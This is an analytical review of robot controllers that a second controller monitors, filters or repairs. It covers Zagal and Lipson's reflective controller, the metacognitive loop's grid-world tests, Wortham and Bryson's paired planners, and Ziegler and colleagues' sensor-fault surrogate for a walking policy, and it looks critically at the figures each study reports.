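The filtered, damaged controller should steer as the healthy one would have. The search can check this by feeding recorded readings through the models, so it needs no further runs on the damaged robot and no simulation of legs or lights. But if the filtered controller turns slightly more sharply than the healthy one, the robot ends up somewhere else and receives readings that are not in the recording. Small mismatches can build up this way, so the trial on the robot still matters.

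The method fits Minsky's idea of a B-brain that can help an A-brain without knowing the A-brain's goal. The line above contains no reference to blue light, red light or reward. The reflective controller only has to restore the old relation between inputs and outputs.

### Six ways to damage the controller

Zagal and Lipson damaged the innate network in six ways. They estimated how severe each kind of damage was from how much the self-model's weights had to change to reproduce the new behaviour.

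| Damage to the innate network | Change in the self-model |
|---|---|
| Left blue sensor input disconnected | Large |
| Left red sensor input disconnected | Smaller than for blue |
| One internal link cut | About as large as for the blue input |
| Two links to the left steering output cut | About as large as for the blue input |
| Two internal connections exchanged | Small |
| Constant error added to the left steering output | About as large as for the blue input |

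With no damage, the search returned the healthy model unchanged, as it should.

The model was much less useful for locating the damage. When the researchers disconnected the left blue input, the model changed at that input, but also at the blue input on the other side and at one of the steering connections. When they cut a single internal link, the changes spread over most of the network. Even these results came from a self-model with the same layout as the innate network, which a controller working purely from outside would not know. Their standard self-model has a different layout, so a changed weight in it need not correspond to anything in the real controller.

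Weights are a poor guide to faults because different sets of weights can produce identical outputs. For example, swapping two internal nodes along with all their connections changes many weights without changing the behaviour. Starting from the healthy model makes such changes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The repair requires only a model that responds to light as the damaged controller does, so the broken link does not have to be found. Zagal and Lipson compared the robot's reward before damage, after damage and after repair in two arrangements of lights. They report that the filters recovered much of the lost performance in most scenarios.

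The experiments covered only two arrangements, and the simulation was deterministic and always started in the same state, so the results give little idea of how the filters would cope with noise or a different start. The comparison also lacks an obvious rival method, which is to resume evolving the damaged network from its current weights. That might have repaired a single cut link quickly. All six kinds of damage were inside the controller, including the "motor" damage, which was a constant error in a steering output. The experiments didn't include physical damage such as a worn motor or a broken leg, which a surrogate can't detect.

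### Making red look blue

Lipson described the best-known demonstration of the design, which involved no damage, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2011, and Scientific American reported it. The innate controller had learned to chase dots of blue light and avoid red ones. The researchers then reversed the rule and rewarded the robot for chasing red and avoiding blue. The reflective controller filtered the sensor data so that red dots looked blue and blue dots looked red. The innate controller kept chasing dots that looked blue, so the robot chased red ones. In Scientific American's podcast *Self-Aware Robots?* (2011), the journalist Charles Choi described this as one brain fooling the other.

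The reflective controller needs more information to adapt to the new reward rule than to repair damage. The old behaviour now loses the robot points, so restoring it would be useless. According to Lipson, the second controller modelled both how the first behaved and whether it succeeded. With a model of success, it can search for filters that should raise the reward under the new rule, then try them on the robot.

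Lipson said the robot adapted after four to 10 physical experiments, whereas traditional evolutionary methods would need thousands. The main practical argument for the approach was that it saved trials on the robot. According to the abstract of Lipson's talk, published by the AAAS (2011), self-reflection speeds up adaptation by reducing the cost of physical experiments.

A number as low as four is plausible. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the four light readings, as in the simulated robot, and the reflective controller doesn't know the weights:

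reward = w₁ × (blue left) + w₂ × (red left) + w₃ × (red right) + w₄ × (blue right)

Each trial gives one equation relating the total reward to the total light each sensor received. Four sufficiently different trials determine the four unknown weights. Under the old rule the weights are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and under the new one every sign is reversed. Lipson's account doesn't explain how the reflective controller learned the new rule, so this calculation shows only that a few trials could provide enough information to learn it.

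It is less clear what a "physical experiment" was. Choi mentioned lights that projected dots on the ground, which suggests a real robot, and said that the work had not yet been published. But the task is the same as that of the simulated six-legged robot of 2009, and Lipson's group had used the word "physical" loosely before. *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change* (Bongard and Lipson, 2004) puts it in quotation marks when describing the damaged robot that the method had to repair, which suggests that this robot was simulated. The safest reading is that the 2011 figure counts trials on the target robot, which may itself have been simulated, and not trials inside the reflective controller's models. Lipson's account also omits how many times the team repeated the experiment and how much reward the robot recovered.

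The comparison with "thousands" overstates the new method's advantage. Evolving the steering from scratch took about 1,000 evaluations in three arrangements of lights, which would come to some 3,000 runs, but a robot that can already chase one colour has much less to learn. There are only 24 ways to connect four sensors to four inputs. A program that tried the 23 alternatives to the current wiring in random order would find the right one after 12 attempts on average, assuming that one trial is enough to recognise it. The new method's four to 10 trials are fewer than that, but not hundreds of times fewer.

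### What an input filter can and cannot do

A robot with an input filter f takes the action π(f(o)), where π is the policy and o is the observation. The filter can't undo a fault if the right action is one that π never takes for any observation. It also can't undo a fault if the robot would have to act differently in two situations that produce the same observation, because the filter's only input is o.

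A fault in the sensors turns the true observation o into a false one, h(o). If h is reversible, the filter can apply the reverse operation, written h⁻¹, and the policy receives the truth:

π(h⁻¹(h(o))) = π(o)

**Swapped sensors** are a case of this. With the lamp on the left, the lamp robot's true readings might be (0.8, 0.3). If someone has crossed the cables, the policy receives (0.3, 0.8) and turns away from the lamp. A filter that swaps the two numbers restores (0.8, 0.3). This repair is exact for every possible pair of readings, so the robot behaves as if the cables had never been crossed.

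Subtracting an offset of 0.3 is almost as easy, and it restores the true value exactly in dim light. Near the lamp, the correction is wrong because the sensor can't report more than 1. True values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 all arrive as 1, and the filter turns all three into 0.7.

**A dead sensor** loses the information altogether. Suppose the left sensor always returns 0. The true readings (0.2, 0.5), with the lamp on the right, and (0.8, 0.5), with the lamp on the left, both arrive as (0, 0.5). The policy sets the right wheel to L, so that wheel should run at 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. But the filter has to send the policy the same pair both times. Its best choice for these two cases is to replace the 0 with 0.5, which makes the right wheel wrong by 0.3 each time, so the robot drives straight ahead when it should turn.

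Only other information can help. A filter with a memory could estimate what the left sensor would read now from what the right sensor measured a moment ago, when the robot was facing another way. This works if the lamp stays still, but less well if it moves. A third light sensor or a camera would be better.

The disconnected inputs in the 2009 experiments are a different problem from a dead sensor. Zagal and Lipson describe cutting the connection into the innate network, so the sensor itself was presumably still working. A filter placed before the cut could receive the sensor's reading and pass it on by another route, for instance by reporting less red on the left whenever there is more blue there. A successful repair of this damage is therefore not evidence that a filter can replace a dead sensor.

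Changing the sensor readings also can't supply **a missing skill**. The lamp robot's first controller only commands wheel speeds from 0 to 1, so no pair of readings, true or false, will make the robot reverse away from a wall. An output filter could do that by turning a positive command into a negative one. The French team's hexapod found a gait that avoided relying on a broken leg, but neither kind of filter could do this for the six-legged robot here, because each of its steering outputs scales nine motors at once.

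The limit applies to single actions, so a filter can still combine the available actions into new sequences. If a filter ignored the lamp robot's sensors and always sent the policy the values (0.8, 0.4), the robot would drive in circles, which it never learned to do. A filter on the six-legged robot could report blue light as blue while it was dim and as red once it became bright. The robot should then approach each blue light and turn away before reaching it.

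A complex enough filter can therefore take over the steering. In the circling example, the filter sets the wheel speeds and the policy just passes them on. The claim that the reflective controller reuses the innate controller's skills is most convincing when the filter is simple, such as one that swaps two colours.

### Why the colours were easy to reverse

The colour reversal changes the reward but leaves every part of the robot working, and a filter that swaps the red and blue readings can handle it perfectly. With its readings swapped, the robot receives the same inputs that the original robot would receive on a floor where the lights moved the same way but had their colours exchanged, so it follows the same path. The new rule also gives the same reward on the real floor as the old rule would have given on the recoloured one. The filtered robot therefore chases red as well as the original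 chased blue.

This argument assumes that the red and blue lights are similar in number, brightness and movement, and that the two sensors on each leg respond equally well and are in nearly the same position. Both conditions are easy to arrange in an experiment. If the red lights moved twice as fast, the swap would still be the obvious filter, but the innate controller would be chasing faster targets than it evolved to catch.

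Few new tasks are exact mirror images of the old one. No filter could make the robot follow a rule that rewarded green light, because the robot has no sensor for green. A rule that rewarded it for visiting each light once would require a memory of where it had been, and the filter would have to supply most of the new behaviour. The demonstration shows that a second controller can redirect a learned skill without retraining it, but gives little indication of how often a robot will meet a problem that a redirected skill can solve.

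### Bongard's question about scale

In the same Scientific American article, Bongard, who was not involved in the two-controller work, asked whether self-models would still work on larger machines. He thought it fairly easy to model everything in robots this simple, and he also asked whether the approach would work for robots that model a human or something else complex.

For the reflective controller, the size of the innate controller matters more than the number of moving parts. The innate network had 34 parameters and the standard self-model had 62, nearly twice as many. The six-legged robot had four light readings, whereas a single colour camera image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A self-model small enough to fit quickly will have to leave out most of what a modern camera-based policy does.

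A model also becomes more valuable as the number of sensors grows. Trying every wiring is practical with four sensors, but ten sensors can be connected in 3,628,800 ways. That is too many for a robot to try, so it needs a model to predict which changes are worth testing.

Those predictions are least reliable for combinations of observations that the robot has rarely or never received, and the filter search relies on them most for these combinations. The reflective controller fits its model to observations the robot has received, but a filter may feed the innate controller unfamiliar ones. The search then favours the filter that scores best in the model, even if it does so only because the model is wrong. Such errors are limited in a model with 62 numbers and four inputs, but a surrogate of a camera-based policy could have far more. More varied recordings would help, as would running each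 promising filter on the robot, as Zagal and Lipson's loop does.

Lipson's group also had one real robot model another robot's controller from outside. The first robot watched the second spiral towards a light, and learned to predict its path well enough to lay a trap for it. In one simulator, the learned model's prediction error was about 92 per cent lower than the error from simply assuming the robot would drive straight to the light. In ten tests with real robots it was only about 24 per cent lower, and the results varied widely. The researchers had also given the observer an advantage by building its model with the same network structure as the controller it was predicting.

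Zagal continued the work in Chile, where the Universidad de Chile's *Laboratorio de Síntesis de Máquinas Inteligentes* lists a project called "Self-Reflecting Machines" that ran from 2011 to 2014 with about US$100,000 in funding. A surrogate can be useful without reproducing the whole controller. In 2026, Ziegler and colleagues built one for a walking policy, with the narrower purpose of helping to find and repair a faulty sensor.

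## Supervisors that reason about expectations: the metacognitive loop and a planner that watches a planner

A secondary controller can detect that a primary controller is failing by checking a list of results that should follow when everything works, without predicting the primary controller's commands. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes a robotic vehicle in a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The vehicle hit a fence that its sensors couldn't detect and kept trying to drive forward until someone had to shut it down to save the motors. An accurate surrogate of its controller would have predicted this behaviour and raised no alarm. Checking whether driving forward changed the vehicle's position would have been enough to detect the failure.

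The metacognitive loop, which Anderson and Perlis set out in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), is a general design for a supervisor that reasons about expectations. It has three steps: note that an expectation has failed, assess what might be wrong, and guide a response into place.

Expectations about results can also catch errors that classical fault detection misses, such as the lamp robot driving between two lamps. An engineer can easily specify that the robot should reach a lamp within 30 seconds.

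### From a failed expectation to a response

In the fullest version of the loop, an expectation is a prediction about a value that the supervisor can check. For example, a sensor reading should rise at a certain rate, or an action should achieve its goal before a deadline. Schmill, Oates and colleagues, in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (2008), use the example of a simulated learner that steps left into a square containing a reward. It expects to receive the reward, its horizontal position to fall by one, and its vertical position to stay the same. If someone has moved the reward, only the reward prediction fails.

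The supervisor then works through three linked networks of concepts:

1. The first classifies the symptom, here "reward not received".
2. The second contains possible causes. A missing reward could mean that a sensor has failed or that the learner's model of the world is out of date.
3. The third contains responses. This learner can explore more, learn faster, or discard what it has learned and start again.

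Probabilities on the links make the structure a Bayesian network, so evidence for a symptom raises the probability of its likely causes, and then of the responses that suit them. Earlier versions linked symptoms directly to responses. The researchers added the middle layer of causes because one symptom can have several causes, and some causes become likely only when several symptoms appear together.

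To choose between responses, the supervisor calculates

expected cost = cost of the response × (1 − probability that it works)

and starts with the cheapest. Suppose discarding everything costs 10 and has a 0.8 chance of working, while exploring more costs 3 and has a 0.5 chance. The expected costs are 2 and 1.5, so the learner explores first. If that fails, the supervisor lowers its probability of working, perhaps to zero. The expected cost of exploring rises to 3, and discarding becomes the better choice.

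Under this formula, a response that is certain to work has an expected cost of zero, however much damage it does, so the supervisor would choose a drastic response over a mild one that is slightly less certain to work. Schmill and colleagues also left open how the supervisor should decide that a response has failed, which is difficult because some repairs take time to work.

### Changing the rewards in a grid world

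The measured results come from an earlier, much simpler version of the loop. Anderson and colleagues attached it to a program that learned to collect rewards on a grid of eight by eight squares. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a value, Q, for each possible move from each square. After every move it updates that value:

new Q = old Q + 0.5 × (reward + 0.9 × best Q in the next square − old Q)

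The value of a reward therefore spreads backwards, square by square, along the routes that lead to it. The learner makes the highest-valued move 95 per cent of the time and a random move the other 5 per cent, so it never stops exploring.

The two rewards were in opposite corners. After collecting one, the learner restarted in a random square. The researchers let it make 10,000 moves, abruptly changed the rewards, and measured its performance over the next 10,000. They tested 22 changes, with 20 runs of each. The score was the average reward per move as a share of the ideal. With a reward of 10 in one corner and −10 in the other, for instance, the ideal is 1.43 per move, because the good corner is about seven moves away on average.

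They also gave each change a severity:

severity = (squares where the best direction changes) / 16 + 3 × (penalties that become rewards) + (rewards that become penalties)

Swapping rewards of 19 and 21 scores 0, because the learner can carry on as before. Swapping 10 and −10 scores 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8. This second swap resembles the later reversal of red and blue lights. It is hard specifically for learners, because a learner that has found a penalty in one corner avoids that corner and so rarely discovers that the penalty has become a reward. Even from the next square, the chance of stepping into the corner by accident is 0.05 × 1/4, or 1 in 80 per move.

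Without a supervisor, the learner did worse the more severe the change was, with a correlation of −0.85. The researchers then tried five supervisors, all of which waited for three violated expectations before responding.

The simple supervisor checked only the size of each reward, and responded by discarding everything the learner had learned. This worked much better than doing nothing after a severe change, but did harm after a mild one because it discarded a policy that was still good. The supervisor was also slow to detect a full reversal, because the learner soon stopped visiting the corner where it was now punished and so didn't receive a third unexpected reward.

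The sensitive supervisor also raised an alarm if a reward took three times as long as expected to arrive, or if average reward fell to 85 per cent of its expected level. It reacted faster to severe changes but overreacted to minor problems, and in some runs the learner went through three or four policies.

Two other supervisors used the same alarms but kept the policy and raised the share of random moves to 80 per cent. One held it there for 2,000 moves, and the other let it fall back gradually over the same period.

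The graded supervisor chose its response by scoring most violations from 1 to 4 and adding up three scores. If the total was above 7, it discarded the policy. Otherwise, it temporarily increased exploration. For example, three drops from 35 to 15 score 3 each, for a total of 9, so the learner starts again, while three drops from 21 to 19 score 1 each, so the learner only explores more. After each response, the supervisor ignored new alarms for 2,000 moves to give the remedy time to work.

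| Supervisor | Score over all 10,000 moves after the change | Score over the last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple: discard the policy | 0.545 | not given |
| Sensitive: discard the policy | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Explore heavily, then stop | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Explore heavily, then taper off | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Graded: discard or explore | 0.567 | not given |

The best supervisor improved the average score by about 7 per cent, and the simple one by about 3. These averages combine large gains after severe changes with small losses after mild ones, so the benefit on a real machine would depend on which kind was more common. It would also depend on the time between changes, because heavy exploration gave the worst score over the whole period but the best at the end. If both learners had continued at their final rates, the heavy explorer would have overtaken the unsupervised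 one after about 2,000 more moves.

The researchers designed the graded supervisor to fix the faults of the earlier ones and then tested it on the same 22 changes, so its lead may partly reflect thresholds that suit those changes better than others. The group's accounts of its performance also differ slightly. The 2006 paper describes it as equal to or better than the unsupervised learner in all cases, but *The Metacognitive Loop* (2010), by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, mentions some underperformance after changes of moderate severity.

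In another respect, the comparison put the supervisors at a disadvantage, because the unsupervised learner keeps learning and eventually recovers by itself. Anderson and colleagues point out that monitoring matters more when a system can't adapt, because the damage continues until something intervenes. A robot with a frozen policy is in this position, but it can't use either remedy from the grid world because both rely on further learning.

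More learning can also be the wrong fix for a program that is still training. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) proposes a monitor that tracks whether learning is stable and controls whether it can continue.

### Tanks, rovers and search robots

The grid world offered few ways to fail or to respond to failure. Schmill and colleagues acknowledged that a programmer could have anticipated all the supervisor's choices there and written them into the learner. They therefore moved on to more complicated machines, most of them simulated.

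One was a tank in the video game Bolo. Its supervisor's main expectation was that the tank would survive. A hostile pillbox, an armed post that players can capture, destroyed the tank the first time it encountered one. The supervisor compared this with earlier, successful captures and found that only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank. It then searched for an action known to reduce the armour. It found none, so it ranked the tank's actions by how likely they seemed to help and tried them until firing at the pillbox worked.

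This is more impressive than any correction in the grid world, because nobody had told the program what firing would do to a pillbox. Haidarian and colleagues describe the discovery, but they don't measure how often the tank survived with and without the supervisor.

The group also built a simulated Mars rover with seven actions and eight sensors and internal variables. The researchers could block its route or make a sensor misbehave. The project's final report, *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition* (Perlis and Cox, 2012), also describes simulated search-and-rescue robots. When a robot hit obstacles more often than expected, its supervisor adjusted its speed, the distance it kept from obstacles and the time it spent planning a path.

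Perlis and Cox also connected the software to physical robots at three institutions. They report that the loop improved every type of system they tried, but they give no figures for the rover, the search robots or the physical machines. The evidence that the loop helps robots is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it helps a learner on a grid.

### A planner that adjusts another planner

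In *A Role for Action Selection in Consciousness* (2016), Robert Wortham and Joanna Bryson at the University of Bath tested a simpler supervisor on many more simulated robots. Each robot had two copies of the same reactive planner, a program that chooses actions from a prioritised set of drives written by a person. Sensor readings determine which drives are active. The first planner moves the robot, and the second can change the first one's priorities.

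The first planner has drives to explore, avoid walls, and interact with other robots. When two robots meet, they stop for 200 simulator ticks. The priority of interacting then drops and gradually rises again. In a crowded world, the robots meet so often that they have little time to explore.

The second planner monitors the time between interactions. It lowers the priority of interacting if the average over three interactions falls below 1,000 ticks, then restores the original priority after 1,000 ticks.

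Wortham and Bryson simulated populations of 2 to 1,000 robots, running each size once with the second planner and once without it. With 1,000 robots, the average time between interactions was 310 ticks without the second planner and 885 with it. Increasing the population from 2 to 1,000 reduced the share of robots in motion by 60 per cent without the second planner and by less than 20 per cent with it.

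These two results are largely the same result measured in two ways. A robot that stops for 200 of every 310 ticks can move at most 35 per cent of the time, and one that stops for 200 of every 885 can move 77 per cent of the time. Even the 885-tick interval is shorter than the 1,000 ticks at which the second planner intervenes, perhaps because that planner waits for three interactions before acting and later restores the old priority.

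The effect is large, but the design nearly guarantees it, because the second planner measures how often a robot interacts and then makes interaction less likely. A single planner whose interaction drive recovered more slowly after each meeting might have produced the same behaviour, so it would have been a more informative comparison. Wortham and Bryson also didn't measure how much of the world the robots explored, although exploration was the purpose of the intervention.

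They conclude that two simple planners can maintain a robot's performance as its surroundings change. They call the combination a "second-order Darwinian mind", after the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a mind whose behaviours are hardwired. They also describe the adjustment as real-time learning, which somewhat overstates it. The second planner restores the old priority each time, so the robot responds to its hundredth crowded period as it did to its first.

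They say explicitly that the robots are not conscious in any significant sense. They suggest that the "I" in human consciousness may be no more than an internal narrative, which layers of mechanism could generate by registering one another's states. The experiment shows that one layer can usefully regulate another, but it doesn't test whether such layers produce a narrative, since the robots have none.

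### What other architectures record, and how rarely anyone tests them

The metacognitive loop belongs to a larger family of programs that monitor their own processing. Nolte and colleagues reviewed those that record this processing over time and use the record to improve. Their definition of metacognition excludes models of the body. They screened 5,320 search results and found 101 relevant reports on about 36 architectures (their own total varies between 35 and 37). They included later versions of the metacognitive loop but left out one that recorded only what its host did in the world, not what happened inside the host.

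Most of these programs record a series of events, such as inferences or memory searches, usually with their inputs and outputs. About 56 per cent store the record purely as symbols that a program can reason about. Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program, links its events into a graph of causes. In one example, running out of petrol leads to an inference, which leads to the conclusion that someone should have filled the tank when it was low. If an explanation fails, Meta-AQUA compares the graph with known patterns of failure, each linked to a likely cause and a way to learn from it. Other programs record a level of confidence in a conclusion, or the reasons for a decision.

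Researchers have rarely tested whether self-monitoring helps. Only six of the architectures, about 17 per cent, were compared numerically with and without it. Five did consistently better with it. For example, as researchers made more and more teaching materials unavailable, a tutoring program recommended valid ones 98 per cent of the time with self-monitoring and 71 per cent without. The sixth, ACT-R, generally did worse with self-monitoring, except when the researchers randomised the problem or made it smaller.

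The lack of tests is partly excusable, since switching off the upper level would reveal little in programs that can't function at all without it. But Nolte and colleagues also found no numerical comparison between two different architectures, and only one real-world experiment, with a robot that played games about as hard as tic-tac-toe. The grid-world study, with its 22 changes and a learner without a supervisor for comparison, was unusually thorough for this field.

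### Who writes the expectations

The main weakness of these supervisors is that a person has to decide in advance what should happen and what to do if it doesn't. Haidarian and colleagues state that the designer of the host system supplies the first expectations, although the loop can later adjust them or learn new ones. The vehicle at the fence is a persuasive example partly because the missing expectation is obvious in hindsight. If the designers had added a metacognitive loop but not that expectation, the vehicle would probably have kept pushing.

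The loop also needs more information than Minsky's B-brain, which could help without knowing the A-brain's goal. The first requirement in *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* is that a system know its goals, actions and results well enough to detect when it is not achieving the goals.

Cox and Perlis, who defend the metacognitive loop, argue in *Self-adjusting autonomous systems* (2011) that programming a reaction for every class of failure has proved intractable. They say a designer needs only a small set of general failures, linked to a small set of general responses. Haidarian and colleagues suggest responses such as trying again, asking for help, checking the equipment, making small random movements and shutting down. They compare these to how people muddle through unfamiliar situations.

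Anderson and colleagues add that a system is much easier to monitor than the world around it. The world has endless details, most of them irrelevant, but a few measures of a machine's performance will usually reveal any change that matters. The one exception they accept is a large reward that appears in a corner the learner avoids. The learner's performance stays the same, so nothing prompts the supervisor to investigate.

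This reply is convincing for responses but less so for expectations. Almost any robot can stop or ask for help without a diagnosis, and the tank found its own remedy by trying the actions it already had. But the general expectations in the grid world all depend on a numerical reward, which a robot folding laundry in someone's home doesn't receive. A designer would have to specify what a well-folded shirt looks like on camera, or find some other sign of success.

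A supervisor can also learn its expectations from normal operation. Nolte and colleagues describe a program that records which of its rules fire in each cycle while it is working normally. If a rule that fired in every cycle later fails to fire, the program treats that rule as damaged and tries to restore it from a backup. Nobody has to write the expectations, but unusual behaviour is often harmless, as Agia argued about unusual observations. The program's developers later extended it to detect unfamiliar activity too, and to respond to an anomaly only if performance also fell below the lowest level recorded in training.

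## Finding and repairing a faulty sensor from outside a walking policy

A supervisor that has learned a robot's normal operation can detect odd behavior, but it must identify the faulty sensor before it can repair it. In October 2026, Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a program could do this for a frozen walking policy using only the policy's inputs and outputs. The program models how the policy reacts to each sensor, identifies the sensor most responsible for the policy's strange commands, and corrects or replaces that sensor's reading before the policy receives it. Zagal and Lipson's input filters were an earlier form of the idea, but they needed an evolutionary search to find each filter, while Ziegler's program uses its diagnosis to determine which reading to change.

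The policy comes from *One Policy to Run Them All* (Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a single network trained to control 16 robots with two, four or six legs. Ziegler and colleagues ran it on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The policy sends each joint a new target 50 times a second.

### A steady gait plus corrections

A robot walking at constant speed makes nearly the same movements in every stride. The surrogate therefore splits each command into a part that repeats and a part that depends on the sensors:

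command = gait(phase, speed) + correction

The phase is the robot's position within the stride, from 0 to 1, and it restarts whenever the front left foot touches the ground. The gait part is a sum of smooth waves that ignores the sensors. The correction, which the surrogate limits to between −0.15 and 0.15, covers the rest. Before that limit applies, it is a sum with one term for each of 57 inputs:

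correction = baseline(phase, speed) + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₅₇

Each term multiplies a reading, z, by a sensitivity that can change over the stride:

c = z × [a + b × sin(2π × phase) + d × cos(2π × phase)]

The numbers a, b and d depend on the commanded speed, and the program fits them separately for each pair of input and joint. A joint angle can therefore have a large effect while the foot is on the ground and a small one while it is in the air.

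Because the correction is a plain sum, the program can calculate how much each sensor added to a command. The policy's network almost certainly doesn't compute its commands this way, and Ziegler and colleagues don't claim that it does.

They fitted the surrogate to 64,000 pairs of observations and commands, about 21 minutes of walking. They then added 32,000 of the policy's commands from runs in which the policy and the surrogate took turns controlling the robot. These runs took the robot into situations it would rarely reach under the policy alone.

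### Tracing a strange correction to one sensor

The program divides the stride into 20 equal parts. For each part, it stores the average and standard deviation of the correction to each joint in healthy walking. It flags any later correction more than two standard deviations from the average for that part of the stride.

It then scores each sensor by adding up, over all the flagged corrections,

(sensor's contribution now − its normal contribution) × direction

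where the direction is +1 if the correction is too high and −1 if it is too low. A sensor's score rises when it pushes a correction further in the abnormal direction and falls when it pushes back. The program compares 34 sensors this way, treating the gyroscope's three numbers as one sensor, and selects the one with the highest score.

In one test, the encoder that measures the angle of the rear left thigh read 0.3 too high, or about 17 degrees if the unit is radians. A hard impact can shift a joint reading like this, as can a failure of the homing procedure, which a robot uses to find its joints' zero positions (*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, 2026). With this fault, the Go2 drifted sideways, and it walked successfully in only 3 of 16 episodes.

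To illustrate the scoring with invented numbers, suppose the correction to one joint normally averages 0.01 at a certain point in the stride, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the fault raises it to 0.10. The gap of 0.09 is three standard deviations, so the program flags it. The program then adds the difference between each sensor's contribution and its normal value to that sensor's score: 0.08 for the thigh encoder, 0.02 for the gyroscope and −0.01 for the gravity sensor.

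In the recordings of the faulty robot, the thigh encoder accounted for 49 per cent of the abnormal correction. That share is plausible even if only one sensor is broken, because the healthy sensors also detect the abnormal motion of a robot that drifts sideways.

This may also be why a simpler method did badly. It selected the sensor whose readings were furthest from their normal values for that phase, and identified only 8 of 37 faults. The additive surrogate, which counts an unusual reading only to the extent that the policy reacts to it, identified 27.

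### Replacing a reading or subtracting its bias

The program has two main repairs, and it chooses between them by how much the sensor's reading normally varies over a stride.

A thigh swings back and forth, so its encoder's reading varies a lot. When that encoder is faulty, the program discards its reading and sends the policy the average healthy value for the current phase of the gait. With this repair, the Go2 stopped drifting and walked successfully in all 16 new episodes, even though the policy received no real measurement of that thigh's angle.

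For a sensor whose reading stays fairly steady, the program keeps a running estimate of the error and subtracts it:

new error estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (reading − normal reading)

repaired reading = reading − error estimate

The estimate starts at zero and updates at every step. If the error is constant, the estimate reaches half the error's size after 1.4 seconds and 90 per cent after 4.6 seconds. It changes too slowly to absorb much of a brief event. During a shove that lasts a fifth of a second, it absorbs less than a tenth of the change in the reading, so the policy can still react.

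Because the repair works slowly, it can't distinguish a lasting sensor error from a lasting change in the world. If it were correcting the gravity sensor while the robot climbed a long hill, it would gradually remove the slope from the reading.

The sensors that report whether a foot is touching the ground get a cruder repair, a constant value.

### How much walking the repairs restored

Ziegler and colleagues simulated 37 faults, including constant offsets, stuck readings, slow drift, missing readings and sudden spikes. They tested repairs on 20 of them, with 16 starting states each. They ran every combination twice, once undisturbed and once with a sideways or lengthwise shove in a random direction after six seconds, for a total of 640 episodes of 20 seconds each. To count as walking, the robot had to stay up and keep its average forward and sideways speeds within 0.125 metres per second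 of the commanded 0.5 and 0.

For most methods, the program diagnosed the fault from 16 earlier recordings and applied the repair from the start of a new episode. In the online version, it had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault within a single episode.

| How the program chose the sensor to repair | Faults identified, of 37 | Episodes walked, of 640 | Episodes without a fall, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
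| No repair | – | 259 | 373 |
| Most unusual reading | 8 | 248 | 361 |
| Boosted-tree surrogate | 5 | 277 | 361 |
| Gradients of the policy | 33 | 408 | 455 |
| Additive surrogate, earlier recordings | 27 | 429 | 467 |
| Additive surrogate, online | – | 382 | 419 |
| Faulty sensor known in advance | 37 | 451 | 494 |

Even a healthy Go2 would not have walked in all 640 episodes, because a shove often pushes it outside the speed limits. In a smaller set with the same mix of shoves, healthy robots walked in 75 of 96 episodes. At that rate they would walk in about 500 of 640, so repair with the faulty sensor known recovered most of the episodes lost to the faults. Repair using the surrogate's diagnosis came within 22 episodes of repair with the sensor known.

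The gradient method measures how much the policy's commands change when each input changes slightly, which requires access to the network. It identified six more faults than the surrogate, a difference that could easily be chance, but led to fewer successful walks. These two comparisons don't cover the same faults, because the repair test left out 17 of the 37.

The improvement differed greatly between two groups of faults, which Ziegler and colleagues report separately. During development, they chose ten of the main faults based on how their method did in early tests. For the nine of those included in the repair test, the share of successful episodes rose from 32 to 76 per cent. For the other eleven faults, it rose from 47 to 60 per cent. These eleven had less room to improve, but the repair still closed less than half the gap to a healthy robot, compared with nearly all of it for the chosen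 nine. The gain of 12 percentage points on the eleven is a better guide to how the method would do on a fault that wasn't chosen based on early results.

### An alarm that can't come before 5.48 seconds

The online version must detect the fault itself. It skips the first half second, then calculates the fraction of corrections it flagged in each second of walking. Once it has five of these fractions, it raises an alarm if their lower quartile is above a threshold. This means about three quarters of the seconds so far have to look abnormal, so a single shove isn't enough to trigger the alarm.

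The team set the threshold at the highest value that this quartile reached in healthy calibration episodes. In 64 further healthy episodes, some with shoves or noisy sensors, the program raised no alarms. It raised an alarm in 454 of the 640 faulty episodes. The median alarm came 5.48 seconds after the start because the program cannot raise one earlier, and 444 of the 454 alarms came at that moment.

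The repair turned 128 failures into successful walks but caused failures in 5 episodes that would have succeeded without it. Online repair still produced 47 fewer successful walks than repair based on earlier recordings. Some gap is expected, since some robots presumably fell before the program could act, and the rest walked with the fault for the first five and a half seconds.

The rule would be much slower to detect a fault that started partway through an episode. The quartile covers every second since the episode began, so if a sensor failed after ten minutes of healthy walking, the program would need roughly another 30 minutes of faulty walking before three quarters of the record looked abnormal. This didn't happen in these tests because every fault was present from the first step. Using only the most recent seconds would fix the problem, but the team would have to recalibrate the threshold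 and count false alarms again.

Sixty-four healthy episodes are also too few to establish that false alarms are rare. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is 5.7 per cent of episodes. At that rate, with 20-second episodes, a robot walking continuously would have about ten false alarms an hour. The researchers also specified whether the sensors were noisy so that the program could use the right threshold. A real robot might not have this information.

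### Equal accuracy, unequal diagnosis

Ziegler and colleagues built a second surrogate from boosted trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. This surrogate used the same data, inputs and gait model as the additive one. They used a standard technique to divide its predictions into contributions from each sensor.

During healthy walking, the two surrogates predicted the policy's commands almost equally well, with an R² (the share of the variation in the commands that a model accounts for) of 0.9764 for the trees and 0.9766 for the additive surrogate. But the trees identified only 5 of the 37 faults. Repairs based on them led to 277 successful walks, 18 more than with no repair, and that difference could be due to chance.

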